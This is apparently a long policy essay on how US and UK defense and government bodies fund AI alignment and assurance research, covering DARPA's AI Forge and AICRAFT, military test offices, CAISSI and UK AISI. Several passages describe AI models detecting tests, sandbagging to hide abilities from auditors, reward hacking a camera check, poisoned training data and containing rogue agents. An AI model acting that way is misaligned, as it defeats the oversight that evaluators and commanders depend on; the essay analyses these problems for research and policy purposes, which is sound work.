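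DARPA also takes up evaluation awareness, an agent's ability to tell a test from real use. It wants evaluations that predict how an agent will perform in real use, including how often it will fail in rare but catastrophic ways. The rates of such failures are hard to estimate even if the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If n independent trials produce no failures, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing at that confidence level that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 trials without one. If the agent can recognize the trials, this bound applies only to how often it fails when it believes it is being tested.

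The challenge closest to the core of alignment is, oddly, listed under interpretability. DARPA asks how people can evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery that "surpass human expertise". It mentions scalable oversight, the alignment field's term for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check themselves. One approach is to use other AI systems as judges, and DARPA wants researchers to test whether those judges are reliable. This is difficult because a judge that agrees with experts on 95 percent of the problems they can solve may do much worse on problems they cannot.

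Science is a relatively good place to study this because an experiment can eventually show, for example, that a proposed material does not conduct electricity, however clever the argument for it. By contrast, a general who receives a campaign plan from an AI system may never learn whether another plan would have worked better. Methods that succeed in chemistry would still be a good start, and DARPA lists AI research itself among the fields it has in mind.

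The remaining challenges are closer to conventional security and engineering, though alignment researchers could use some of the results. One is to build models that withstand poisoned training data, on the assumption that nobody can check everything in a collection as large as the internet. This is a natural next step after TrojAI, whose teams tried to detect such tampering after it had happened.

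### What DARPA has already decided

Continual learning systems keep learning from new data while in use. DARPA wants to protect them from adversaries who feed them misleading data, and acknowledges that the security problems are profound. But it starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks".

Many alignment researchers would want to test that position before accepting it. If an evaluator approves a system on Monday and it keeps learning from new data, by Friday it may have picked up a habit that nobody intended, even if no adversary interfered. The evaluator's evidence concerns only Monday's version. DARPA describes the danger mainly as manipulation by an enemy, so a team interested in accidental changes would have to adapt its work to that focus.

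DARPA's reason is that periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. This is plausible for software that identifies radio signals, if an enemy changes its signals every day. It is less persuasive for an agent that orders supplies, which could probably wait a week for an approved update. The balance between benefit and risk surely differs between systems, and a team could do a valuable project on when the benefit outweighs the risk, but DARPA's wording treats that question as already settled.

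The harm from this may be limited. Military users may adopt continual learning whatever researchers advise, and a method for detecting when a system has changed for the worse would help both opponents and supporters of the practice. DARPA also states its assumption openly, so a team can decide whether to accept it before applying.

DARPA bases the whole program on the hypothesis that research in these areas can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Alignment research might instead show that some kind of agent is unfit for use and that nobody knows how to fix it. A commander should want to know that, but the result would be awkward for a program founded on that hypothesis.

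### The second list

By late November 2026, the forum's website had a new list of nine challenges, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The list adds AI assurance as a fourth area.

| Area | First list, June 2026 | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| AI interpretability | Causes of a model's behavior; failures after long sequences of steps; automated explanations; agents' decisions; evaluation of AI systems for science | Predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
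| AI control | Steerable models; records of where components came from; containing agents; correcting agents during operation; evaluations that predict performance | Keeping agents within authorized bounds; checking steerability as objectives and conditions change; controlling autonomous research and development |
| Adversarial robustness | Poisoned training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Protecting missions against adaptive adversaries; keeping AI secure and available through compromise and disruption |
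| AI assurance | Not a separate area | Verifying scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise; maintaining assurance over time |

The most striking addition for alignment researchers is the challenge on autonomous research and development. They have long worried that AI systems will take over building their successors and that people will lose track of what those systems are doing. DARPA mentioned a rogue "AI scientist" in the first list as one reason to contain agents, and in the second list it made controlling such systems a separate challenge. Marge's August slides may help explain the change, since they apply the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in February. The slides give no evidence for that description, but it suggests the program manager takes the prospect seriously.

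The problem of checking scientific work beyond human expertise also remains, but it is now listed under assurance, where it fits better. The other assurance challenge is how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program began pursuing much the same goal for vehicles in 2018.

Other changes are less welcome. In June, DARPA presented causal interpretability as the start of a broadly applicable science of model behavior. The closest item on the new list is "Establish Causal Accountability", a title that sounds more like an investigation after an accident. It falls under a guiding question about detecting failures in time to act and correct them. A team could still do basic science under this heading, but it would probably have to present the work differently. Continual learning does not appear in any of the new titles.

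DARPA could not have based the second list on results from the first. Universities had until June 22 to describe their capabilities, the competition came after that, and each project runs for 12 months. A team that wins an award can expect about two new lists before its project ends. An unsuccessful team can revise its idea and try again, but only if the idea fits the current challenges.

Marge presents the fast pace as a remedy for rigid, multi-year government procurement. The pace has advantages in a field where new models appear every few months, and DARPA can quickly drop a question that no longer matters. It is harder on doctoral students, who need several years of funding and a subject that will still interest the funder at the end. DARPA says it wants to build "a durable research ecosystem", but universities have no promise of money beyond the first year.

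The second round's dates were also uncertain. GovSignals had promised a schedule for October 23, but in late November the forum's home page still listed it as forthcoming.

### AICRAFT and the two-week experiment

AICRAFT stands for Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent. It is a seedling, DARPA's term for a small project to explore whether a larger one would be worthwhile. AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research group, runs it for DARPA. The funding is category 6.1 (basic research), so a project does not need a military application.

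AE Studio hypothesizes that alignment researchers have more good ideas than time to test them. They either run the experiments themselves or spend their time managing people who do. Engineers who can build and train AI models far outnumber alignment specialists, so a specialist with a ready-made engineering team might test many more ideas.

AE Studio took applications until March 27, 2026, and planned to choose six researchers. The core of the application was a 500-word abstract, and AE Studio expected the form to take under ten minutes. Each researcher would give about two hours a week for two weeks and receive a $1,000 stipend. AE Studio's team would contribute at least 60 hours of work, or at least 15 for each hour of the researcher's time, along with cloud computing and access to frontier models. At the end, the researcher would receive a report on the results, and AE Studio would recommend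 promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension.

AE Studio chose the proposals itself and set few limits on their subject. It particularly wanted risky ideas that an employer or an ordinary grant would not support. This fits its argument that talent and money in alignment are concentrated on a few agendas and that many neglected ideas are worth trying.

AICRAFT therefore gives researchers much more freedom to choose questions than AI Forge does, but each pilot lasts only two weeks. That is enough time to find out whether a new training method makes a small model less likely to deceive its user in a simple test, but not whether the effect lasts through further training or appears in much larger models. A failed pilot would be particularly hard to interpret, because the idea might be wrong or the engineers might have needed more time to get it working.

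The design also makes it hard to test AE Studio's hypothesis about engineering time. There are only six pilots and no comparison group, such as researchers who receive the same amount of money to spend as they like. If two pilots produce good results, DARPA will not know whether those researchers would have got them anyway. AE Studio also has an interest in the answer. It chooses the ideas, does the work and recommends which pilots to extend, and it offers its alignment research to government agencies as a contractor.

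At least one prospective applicant asked who would own the intellectual property and what publishing would require. These questions matter because other researchers will need the code and data, as well as the report, if a pilot produces a better training method. AI Forge's open-source rule settles much of this in advance.

AE Studio described AICRAFT as, to its knowledge, DARPA's first direct engagement with the alignment community. It hoped that successful pilots would persuade the government to invest much more in alignment. Some people in the community object to any work with the military.

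It planned to tell applicants its decisions by late April 2026. AE Studio's web page about its alignment and government work does not mention AICRAFT, its participants or its results. Even a short public account of the six pilots, including the ones that failed, would help other funders decide whether to copy the arrangement.

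## Military test offices and national-security AI institutes

Most military test offices and government AI institutes spend their money evaluating particular systems, and few fund research into how to evaluate systems that nobody yet knows how to test. They may still be longer-lasting hosts for alignment research than DARPA's AI Forge, because the officials who approve weapons will need evidence about AI for as long as the armed forces buy it, while DARPA can replace AI Forge's list of challenges every six months.

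### From the laboratory to the field

American weapons usually go through developmental testing and then operational testing. In developmental testing, the office buying the system works with the contractor to find faults and check the design against its specification. In operational testing, a separate agency of the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps gives the system to ordinary troops in conditions as close to combat as it can arrange, often with other troops playing the enemy. The contractor generally cannot take part. By law, a major weapon program normally cannot enter full-rate production until the Pentagon's test director has reported on these trials. The director must judge whether the testing was adequate, whether the weapon is effective and whether troops can keep it working.

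The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office recommends testing an AI model, the machine that contains it, how people use it, and then the whole system in operation. With a drone's image classifier, engineers would start by counting its errors on labeled pictures that weren't used to train it. They would then install it on the drone, where the camera shakes and the processor may be too slow. Next they would watch operators use it, because an operator who accepts every label may do worse than one with no software. Finally, a unit would fly missions with the drone.

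Trials become more expensive at each step, so testers run fewer of them. A laboratory can run the classifier on 100,000 pictures overnight, but a test agency may get only 30 missions. If the drone succeeds in 27 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 73 to 98 percent. Suppose the contractor then updates the software, and the new version succeeds in 24 of 30 missions. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the testers cannot tell whether the update made the drone worse. They could pool the results and report 51 successes in 60, but only if they assume the update changed nothing important.

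AI companies release new models every few months, and a test agency may need longer than that to book a range and assemble the troops. In December 2024 the test director's office issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the officials responsible for developmental testing published a guidebook two months later. These documents help testers plan, but some of the methods testers need don't exist yet.

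### The rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to the Congressional Research Service, Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012. The department issued a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023.

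The department allows such weapons and does not require a person to approve every shot. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. Senior officials review most new designs before formal development begins and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

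If a weapon's behavior changes after testing, for instance because it keeps learning, the department has to test it again. DARPA's view, in the first AI Forge list, is that the benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks, but under this rule a weapon that learned every day would need testing every day. Unless someone invents a much faster way to check what has changed, the department will have to give up continual learning in autonomous weapons.

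The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to help them, but no major new limits on development, as Breaking Defense reported at the time.

On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The September 3 deadline has passed, but no revised text seems to be public.

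*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. Just Security favors tighter definitions without a wholesale rewrite. The broader definition would bring much more software under the directive's reviews and testing. A contractor selling a planning agent for air strikes would then have to show that the agent stays within its instructions. The directive would still not cover an agent that stocks supply depots, or most of the military's other office and logistics software.

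### The test director's staff

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to advise the defense secretary on operational tests and on live-fire tests, which show how well a system survives being hit. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director's staff oversee the military services' tests rather than running them.

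On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

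Hegseth also claimed a saving of $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Even at $250,000 each, 52 civilians would cost only $13 million a year, so almost all of the saving would have to come from contracts and other spending. A USNI News report cited by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) supports this inference, putting the cut to the office's budget at 80 percent, far more than the cut to its staff. In October 2025 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the reduction "dangerous" and warned that it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

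According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had risen to 45 by January 2026. The cyber assessment team went from 10 posts to 5 and back up to 9, while the land warfare team went from 19 to 4 and back up to only 5.

The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO noted that several factors contributed to the drop. The reorganization streamlined some processes, as Hegseth had intended, but GAO found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

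GAO did not measure the effect on AI testing separately, and none of the teams in its staffing figures specializes in AI. The effect is probably bad, though, because the order protected legally required functions. The law requires oversight of major weapon programs, but many AI projects are too small to count as major or use a faster route for prototypes. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of programs on that faster route. Research on how to test a kind of system the military has not yet bought is even easier to label non-essential.

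### The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office

The department set up this office in 2022 by merging several data and AI groups. Its assurance staff give the armed services guidance and tools but do not approve weapons. One of their projects, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, is a collection of mostly open-source software for testing AI models, particularly those that interpret images. It includes an IBM package built on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which DARPA supported through its GARD program, and a package for saliency maps that Kitware first developed in DARPA's XAI program. A test organization can thus help research without starting new projects, by keeping useful software working after the program that produced it has ended.

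The office has also paid for tests of language models. In a pilot it described in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three models on tasks such as summarizing medical notes. They reported over 800 possible faults or biases. This was a sensible way to judge whether a military hospital should use those models, but it wasn't designed to explain why the faults arose.

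The same office's Responsible AI Division teaches the department's principles for AI, which include monitoring systems after they enter service. It had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). KJZZ also describes a GAO review, published in October, of ten out of more than 300 AI projects. Officials on six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Officials on four said their requirements did not match the department's principles, and those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but officials who do not expect to monitor a system are unlikely to ask for better monitoring tools.

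On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after an order from Trump to replace "artificial intelligence" in official language. Existing programs are to continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025, which might bring it closer to researchers, but its largest commitments are outside research. In July the department awarded $821 million for work on the War Data Platform, which the office supports.

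### Buying a test and paying for research

A military office signs a test contract to get an answer about a named system by a certain date. If the contractor flies 30 missions and writes a report, the office has what it paid for, whatever the result. A research grant, by contrast, funds a search for a method that may not exist. An official who has to approve a drone by June therefore has good reason to spend money on the missions rather than the research.

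The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center comes closest to combining the two. It oversees the department's test ranges and runs a science and technology program that pays for new test methods, including methods for AI and autonomy. The money is in category 6.3, however, so a project should produce something testers can use. The program could suit a group with a promising way to measure how an agent behaves when it believes nobody is watching, but probably not one still trying to define deception in an AI system.

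The June 2026 memorandum could increase demand for both kinds of work. In it, the White House told agencies to prioritize research on the reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability of AI. It defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives people give it, which is close to how an alignment researcher might describe their own work. The White House also called for standard national-security test methods within 120 days and for an AI test range.

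But a presidential memorandum cannot appropriate money, and the range is explicitly subject to congressional funding. Agencies could also meet the order with modest engineering, such as making a commercial model follow a particular format more reliably. The definition helps alignment researchers justify a proposal to a defense agency, but they still have to find an agency with a budget for it.

### The US center for testing frontier models

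The civil agency that tests the most capable American models has had three names in about a year and a half. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

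The center has had access that most researchers lack. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that the center could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Most of this work concerns dangerous capabilities and security, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, rather than whether a model has hidden aims of its own. Testers with this access would be well placed to study hidden aims too.

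The center's budget is $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That would pay for six AI Forge projects at the first round's maximum and leave $1 million for the center's own staff and tests. The center therefore works with outsiders mainly through agreements, such as the cooperative research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined that NIST lists among the center's activities. Under the law on such agreements, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its partner.

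The center's leadership has been unstable. The Commerce Department hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. Chris Fall, the replacement, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The center also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

Former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Information reported in October that three senior officials would move there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters say the move could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials will soften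 findings that embarrass the industry. Either way, a center without a permanent director or current publications is a poor host for a ten-year research program, even if its testers are excellent.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British counterpart, UK AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like the American center, tests models before release. ABC News reports that its budget is about eight times the American center's, which implies roughly $80 million a year. It dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025 to emphasize security, but five months later it launched the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research.

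The project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and some teams also receive computing power. Applicants do not have to be British, and they can work on subjects far from any military product, such as complexity theory, game theory and how people judge evidence. Researchers have more freedom to choose questions here than in any of the American bodies, and UK AISI has its own alignment researchers who can recognize a good proposal.

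UK AISI's experiments show why testing needs alignment research. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues from UK AISI and other groups, studied models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them.

The investigators could not reliably tell the models that were holding back from the honest ones. Judging the models by their answers failed because a model can convincingly imitate a weaker one. Methods that looked inside the models were more promising but could raise false alarms. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it could also improve an honest model, so a higher score did not prove that the model had been holding back. A test office that bought only the ordinary test would have recorded low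 scores and might have approved a system without realizing how capable it was. Results from five specially trained models cannot establish how common the problem will be, but they show that adding missions or questions to a test would not necessarily reveal it.

The grants can't guarantee lasting support, because the project's outside partners can leave and a British minister can quickly redirect a government institute.

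### Two smaller institutes

The British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with £8.22 million. Its partners include GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The laboratory studies how adversaries might use AI and attack AI systems. Research on poisoned training data or stolen models would fit well. A researcher who studies goals that models acquire by accident would need a project that involves an attacker, as TrojAI's teams had when they studied planted behavior.

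In the United States, Johns Hopkins University runs the Institute for Assured Autonomy through its engineering school and its Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the defense department. The university and the laboratory started the institute in 2019 with about $30 million. Its academics work with engineers who know how military systems fail, and the academics can publish. This arrangement could help with continuity, because professors and permanent laboratory staff often stay longer than DARPA program managers. But the institute mainly supports people at Johns Hopkins, so it can host a research group there without funding the wider field.

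### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain's national institute for data science and AI opened in 2015 as a charity backed by universities and a research council. It has worked with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, and has also run programs on health, the environment and public policy. In 2024 the government granted it £100 million over five years.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, demanding that it put defense, national security and Britain's "sovereign capabilities" at the core of its work. Kyle also wanted closer ties to the security agencies and leaders whose experience suited the new role, and said the government could review the institute's longer-term funding the following year. In August staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, that the threat to funding could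 cause the institute to collapse. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her resignation in September.

By the end of October, 78 projects that did not fit the new direction had closed, moved to other organizations or finished. Staff had seen cuts to research on housing, health inequalities and detecting harmful material online. Gurr announced a larger effort to protect Britain against cyberattacks and other hostile acts, while keeping some work on health and the environment. The institute continued with a greater focus on defense, still funded by the grant it had received in 2024.

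Kyle's letter was only one of the causes. Managers had begun cutting the number of projects before it arrived, and more than 90 staff had signed a letter in December 2024 saying they lacked confidence in the institute's leaders. Some of the 78 projects had simply ended. Kyle also had a reasonable case that a national institute funded mostly by the government should help with national security.

Even so, the episode shows that civil funding does not necessarily protect a field from military priorities. Kyle changed the institute's direction without a defense contract or a secrecy rule. He was the minister responsible for its main funder, and he mentioned the next funding review. When the priorities changed, a researcher paid from the Turing's general grant had less basis for objecting than a researcher with a DARPA contract, which specifies what the agency has agreed to buy for its duration.

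### Who can pay, and what the others can offer

| Body | Main job | Known resources | Openness | Open-ended research by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US test director | Overseeing operational tests | 45 civilian posts in January 2026 | Reports to Congress; many details are secret | No |
| Super Intelligence Office, formerly the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Military data and AI, with some test tools | No separate figure for assurance | Much test software is public | Little; it mostly buys tools and tests |
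| CAISSI | Evaluating frontier models | $10 million a year | Stopped publishing in 2026 | Collaboration, with little money |
| UK AISI | Evaluating frontier models and studying how to make AI safe | About $80 million a year | Publishes research and software | Yes, through the Alignment Project |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | Protecting Britain from AI-related threats | £8.22 million at launch | Mixed, with intelligence partners | Within AI security |
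| Institute for Assured Autonomy | Research on trustworthy autonomous systems | About $30 million at launch | Academic work is publishable | Mainly for people at Johns Hopkins |
| Alan Turing Institute | National research in data science and AI | £100 million over five years | Academic work is publishable | Mainly its own staff and partners |

Only UK AISI clearly pays outside researchers to study fundamental questions about alignment. The American test offices could still help a great deal if another agency paid the researchers. Their staff know which problems stop officials from approving a system, and they could describe those problems without the secret details, as the vehicle teams in Assured Autonomy had to do.

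They also hold records of systems failing in realistic conditions, which university researchers almost never see. A contractor currently manages the test director's repository of test data, and GAO raised the possibility that the department needs its own. A department repository could include an unclassified portion from the start, with enough detail for outsiders to study why a model that did well in the laboratory failed in the field.

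Testers' greatest power is to refuse approval. If officials required evidence that an agent behaves the same way when it believes nobody is testing it, contractors would have to pay for research on how to get that evidence. But contractors might look for the cheapest evidence an official would accept, and a small, overworked office would struggle to notice that the evidence is poor.

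## Where assurance and alignment ask the same question, and where they part

Test officials are one possible source of military demand for alignment research. AE Studio, the company that runs AICRAFT for DARPA, made a broader case when it invited researchers to apply, arguing that a military cannot field a system that hides its objectives or behaves unpredictably when conditions change. Advanced AI systems may do both, so a military that wants to use them has to pay for alignment research, even if it calls the work something else.

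A year earlier, the company's chief executive had made a related case in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025). He argued that alignment research often improves a system's performance, so people shouldn't treat it as something that slows progress. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models less harmful, and AI companies now use it because it makes better products.

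Rosenblatt also summarized ten recent papers. Several are about getting more math problems right, and none, as he describes them, is about detecting hidden aims. This suggests that companies will pay for alignment research that helps the next product, but that kind of research least needs a military host.

### Accepting the risk

In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, CSIS observes that no military would field a fighter jet without rigorous flight testing. It also says the Defense Department lacks proper ways to evaluate AI, so the comparison describes how the department should act.

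Armies have fielded faulty systems and improved their testing later. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let through a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, says incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing.

In the Department of War's January 9 AI strategy (2026), the defense secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He counted testing rules among the barriers to rapid fielding, asked for the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

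The Navy has since adopted the same tradeoff, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 when it opened six months earlier.

A military clearly can field systems whose alignment nobody has established, but the strategy is weaker evidence that it will forgo assurance. Delay can lead to deaths in a war, and a commander can reasonably tolerate more errors in software that drafts memos than in software that picks targets. The board also cannot waive what the law requires, and CNAS notes that the 2026 defense authorization act requires a standard framework for assessing AI models. Congress can loosen the law, though, and while legislators were debating that year's bill, Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military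 AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that it would roll back requirements to test contractors' claims.

The 30-day target could even strengthen the case for research, because nobody can invent a way to detect hidden aims in 30 days, so testers would need a method that already exists. A department that took the problem seriously would fund such methods years ahead, though one in a hurry would skip the check for hidden aims.

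### Restrictions and simpler systems

A military can also keep an agent it doesn't trust away from anything important. The supply-depot agent might only recommend orders, leaving an officer to approve them. That works for 40 orders a day. With 2,000 a day, spending a minute on each would take more than 33 hours, and the officer would soon be approving them without reading them.

CNAS expects growing pressure to relax restrictions of this kind. A system that analyzes intelligence well is more useful with access to more data, and one that is good at cyber operations works best with an open internet connection. Restrictions therefore postpone the need for alignment. In the meantime, they create demand for research that many alignment researchers also want, on how to contain an untrustworthy agent.

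For many weapons, a simpler system is better than a general frontier model. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a 2026 post about OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon by a writer connected with the company, calls such a model "an extremely poor fit" for directing a weapon. Autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they can work when an enemy jams their radio link, so they need a model small enough to carry on board. Engineers can assure a small model using the methods of Assured Autonomy, with little need for alignment theory.

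The overlap argument is most convincing for planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, because people want a general agent there to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance.

Even so, a military that needs aligned systems may expect someone else to pay for the research, since it buys its most capable models from companies that have their own reasons to make them reliable. CNAS argues in a paper that these companies are too busy competing to invest enough in basic alignment research, and asks NSF, DARPA and IARPA to fill the gap. The recommendation is unsurprising, since Coefficient Giving, a major alignment funder, supported the paper, but the reasoning is plausible and gives the department a good motive to fund alignment research. Officials may still decide against it, because they can always hope that the next model will be better.

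### Stated requirements and real intentions

Assurance usually starts from a written requirement. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe two checks that military testers make. They verify that a system meets its specification, and they validate that it serves its purpose where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. Because of validation, assurance engineers also ask whether the specification was any good.

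Validation works only if somebody can recognize a good result. CNAS recounts an experiment in which people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. A second camera would have shown that the arm had not grasped the object. Alignment researchers want to know what to do when no such extra check is available, for example when an agent's plan is too long for any officer to review.

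People also write requirements that they would not want followed in every situation. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the weapons-policy expert Paul Scharre, describes Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American missiles in 1983. Protocol required him to tell his superiors, who would almost certainly have retaliated. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he did not report one. A machine that followed the protocol would have passed verification. To find the fault in the protocol, a validation team would have had to anticipate that particular false alarm.

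Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute criticize alignment research from the opposite direction. They argue that it confuses a system's safety with its intent, since a system can do exactly what people intended and still hurt someone. The depot agent might stock every depot as the officer wished but route fuel trucks past a school to do it. They are right, so alignment could never replace assurance. They are less convincing when they call it speculative to attribute autonomy to these models. An auditor can find that a model behaves worse when it detects no sign of a test without settling whether the model has real intentions.

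### One use or every use

A drone's classifier has one job, while a general agent may have thousands. Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI assurance with aircraft certification, in which officials approve a particular design under particular rules. No standard procedure exists for approving vehicles in general. They conclude that testers can judge an AI system only in a specific use and against a specific risk threshold. Engineers sometimes express that threshold as a safety integrity level. At level 1, a safety function may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and at level 4 the limit is 0.01 percent.

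This approach suits the drone much better than it suits GenAI.mil, whose users apply the same models to too many tasks for anyone to write an assurance case for each. Suppose 1.5 million people each make ten requests a day, and a model does something seriously harmful once in a million requests. That would be 15 harmful acts a day, scattered across uses that no tester had examined. Alignment researchers look for properties of the model itself, such as honesty about what it has done, that would help in all of these uses.

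Certification also assumes that inspectors know what safe flight looks like. A very capable agent may understand its task better than the tester does. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that the tools for assessing AI "are still emerging".

The problem could get worse as models improve. CNAS points out that greater ability helps a system that is merely unreliable, but makes a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong objective. Such a system may also do well in trials. For example, the agent that learned to go to green squares would do well if every goal in the trials were green.

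Alignment researchers can still learn from assurance engineers how to state claims more precisely. Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies' claims that a model will not try to "strategically undermine" safety measures, because the companies don't define the terms or set a numerical threshold. The objection is fair, and an alignment group that wants defense money should expect to provide both the definitions and the threshold.

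### The operator and everyone else

An assurance team mostly works for the people who will operate the system, but the law also requires it to consider other people. Callahan (2025) argues in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* that testing can help American forces use AI in line with the law of armed conflict. If testers check whether a targeting aid mistakes ambulances for military trucks, both civilians and commanders benefit.

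Some alignment research has a wider aim. The AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) described the problem as building algorithms that pursue the intended goal of "their users, designers, and society in general". CNAS uses "alignment" in the narrower sense of pursuing intended objectives. It also quotes the Pentagon's AI lexicon, which defines alignment by "human preferences or values" without specifying whose.

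A model's operator and its designer can want different things. The Decoder reports that early in 2026 Anthropic insisted on restricting the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Trump administration locked the company out of government systems. A model aligned with its designer would have refused some requests that a model aligned with its operator would accept. In *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, published in the Wall Street Journal, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) wanted systems to stay aligned with "their creators' purposes", a phrase that soon became awkward when Anthropic's purposes conflicted with the government's.

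The January strategy requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, which makes the law the main limit on what operators may ask AI systems to do. A defense program therefore has a reason to study compliance with the law, but much less reason to study what people would want where surveillance law is out of date, or how an AI system should weigh the interests of people in other countries.

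Aligning a model only with its operator is already hard. AI companies usually train models to be honest and avoid harm, but an intelligence agency may want one that withholds secrets from colleagues without clearance and helps deceive an enemy. The agency also has to be sure that the model never deceives the agency itself. CNAS calls this "a meaningfully harder problem", and a defense agency has more reason than most funders to pay for work on it.

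### Rewriting an alignment question as a defense proposal

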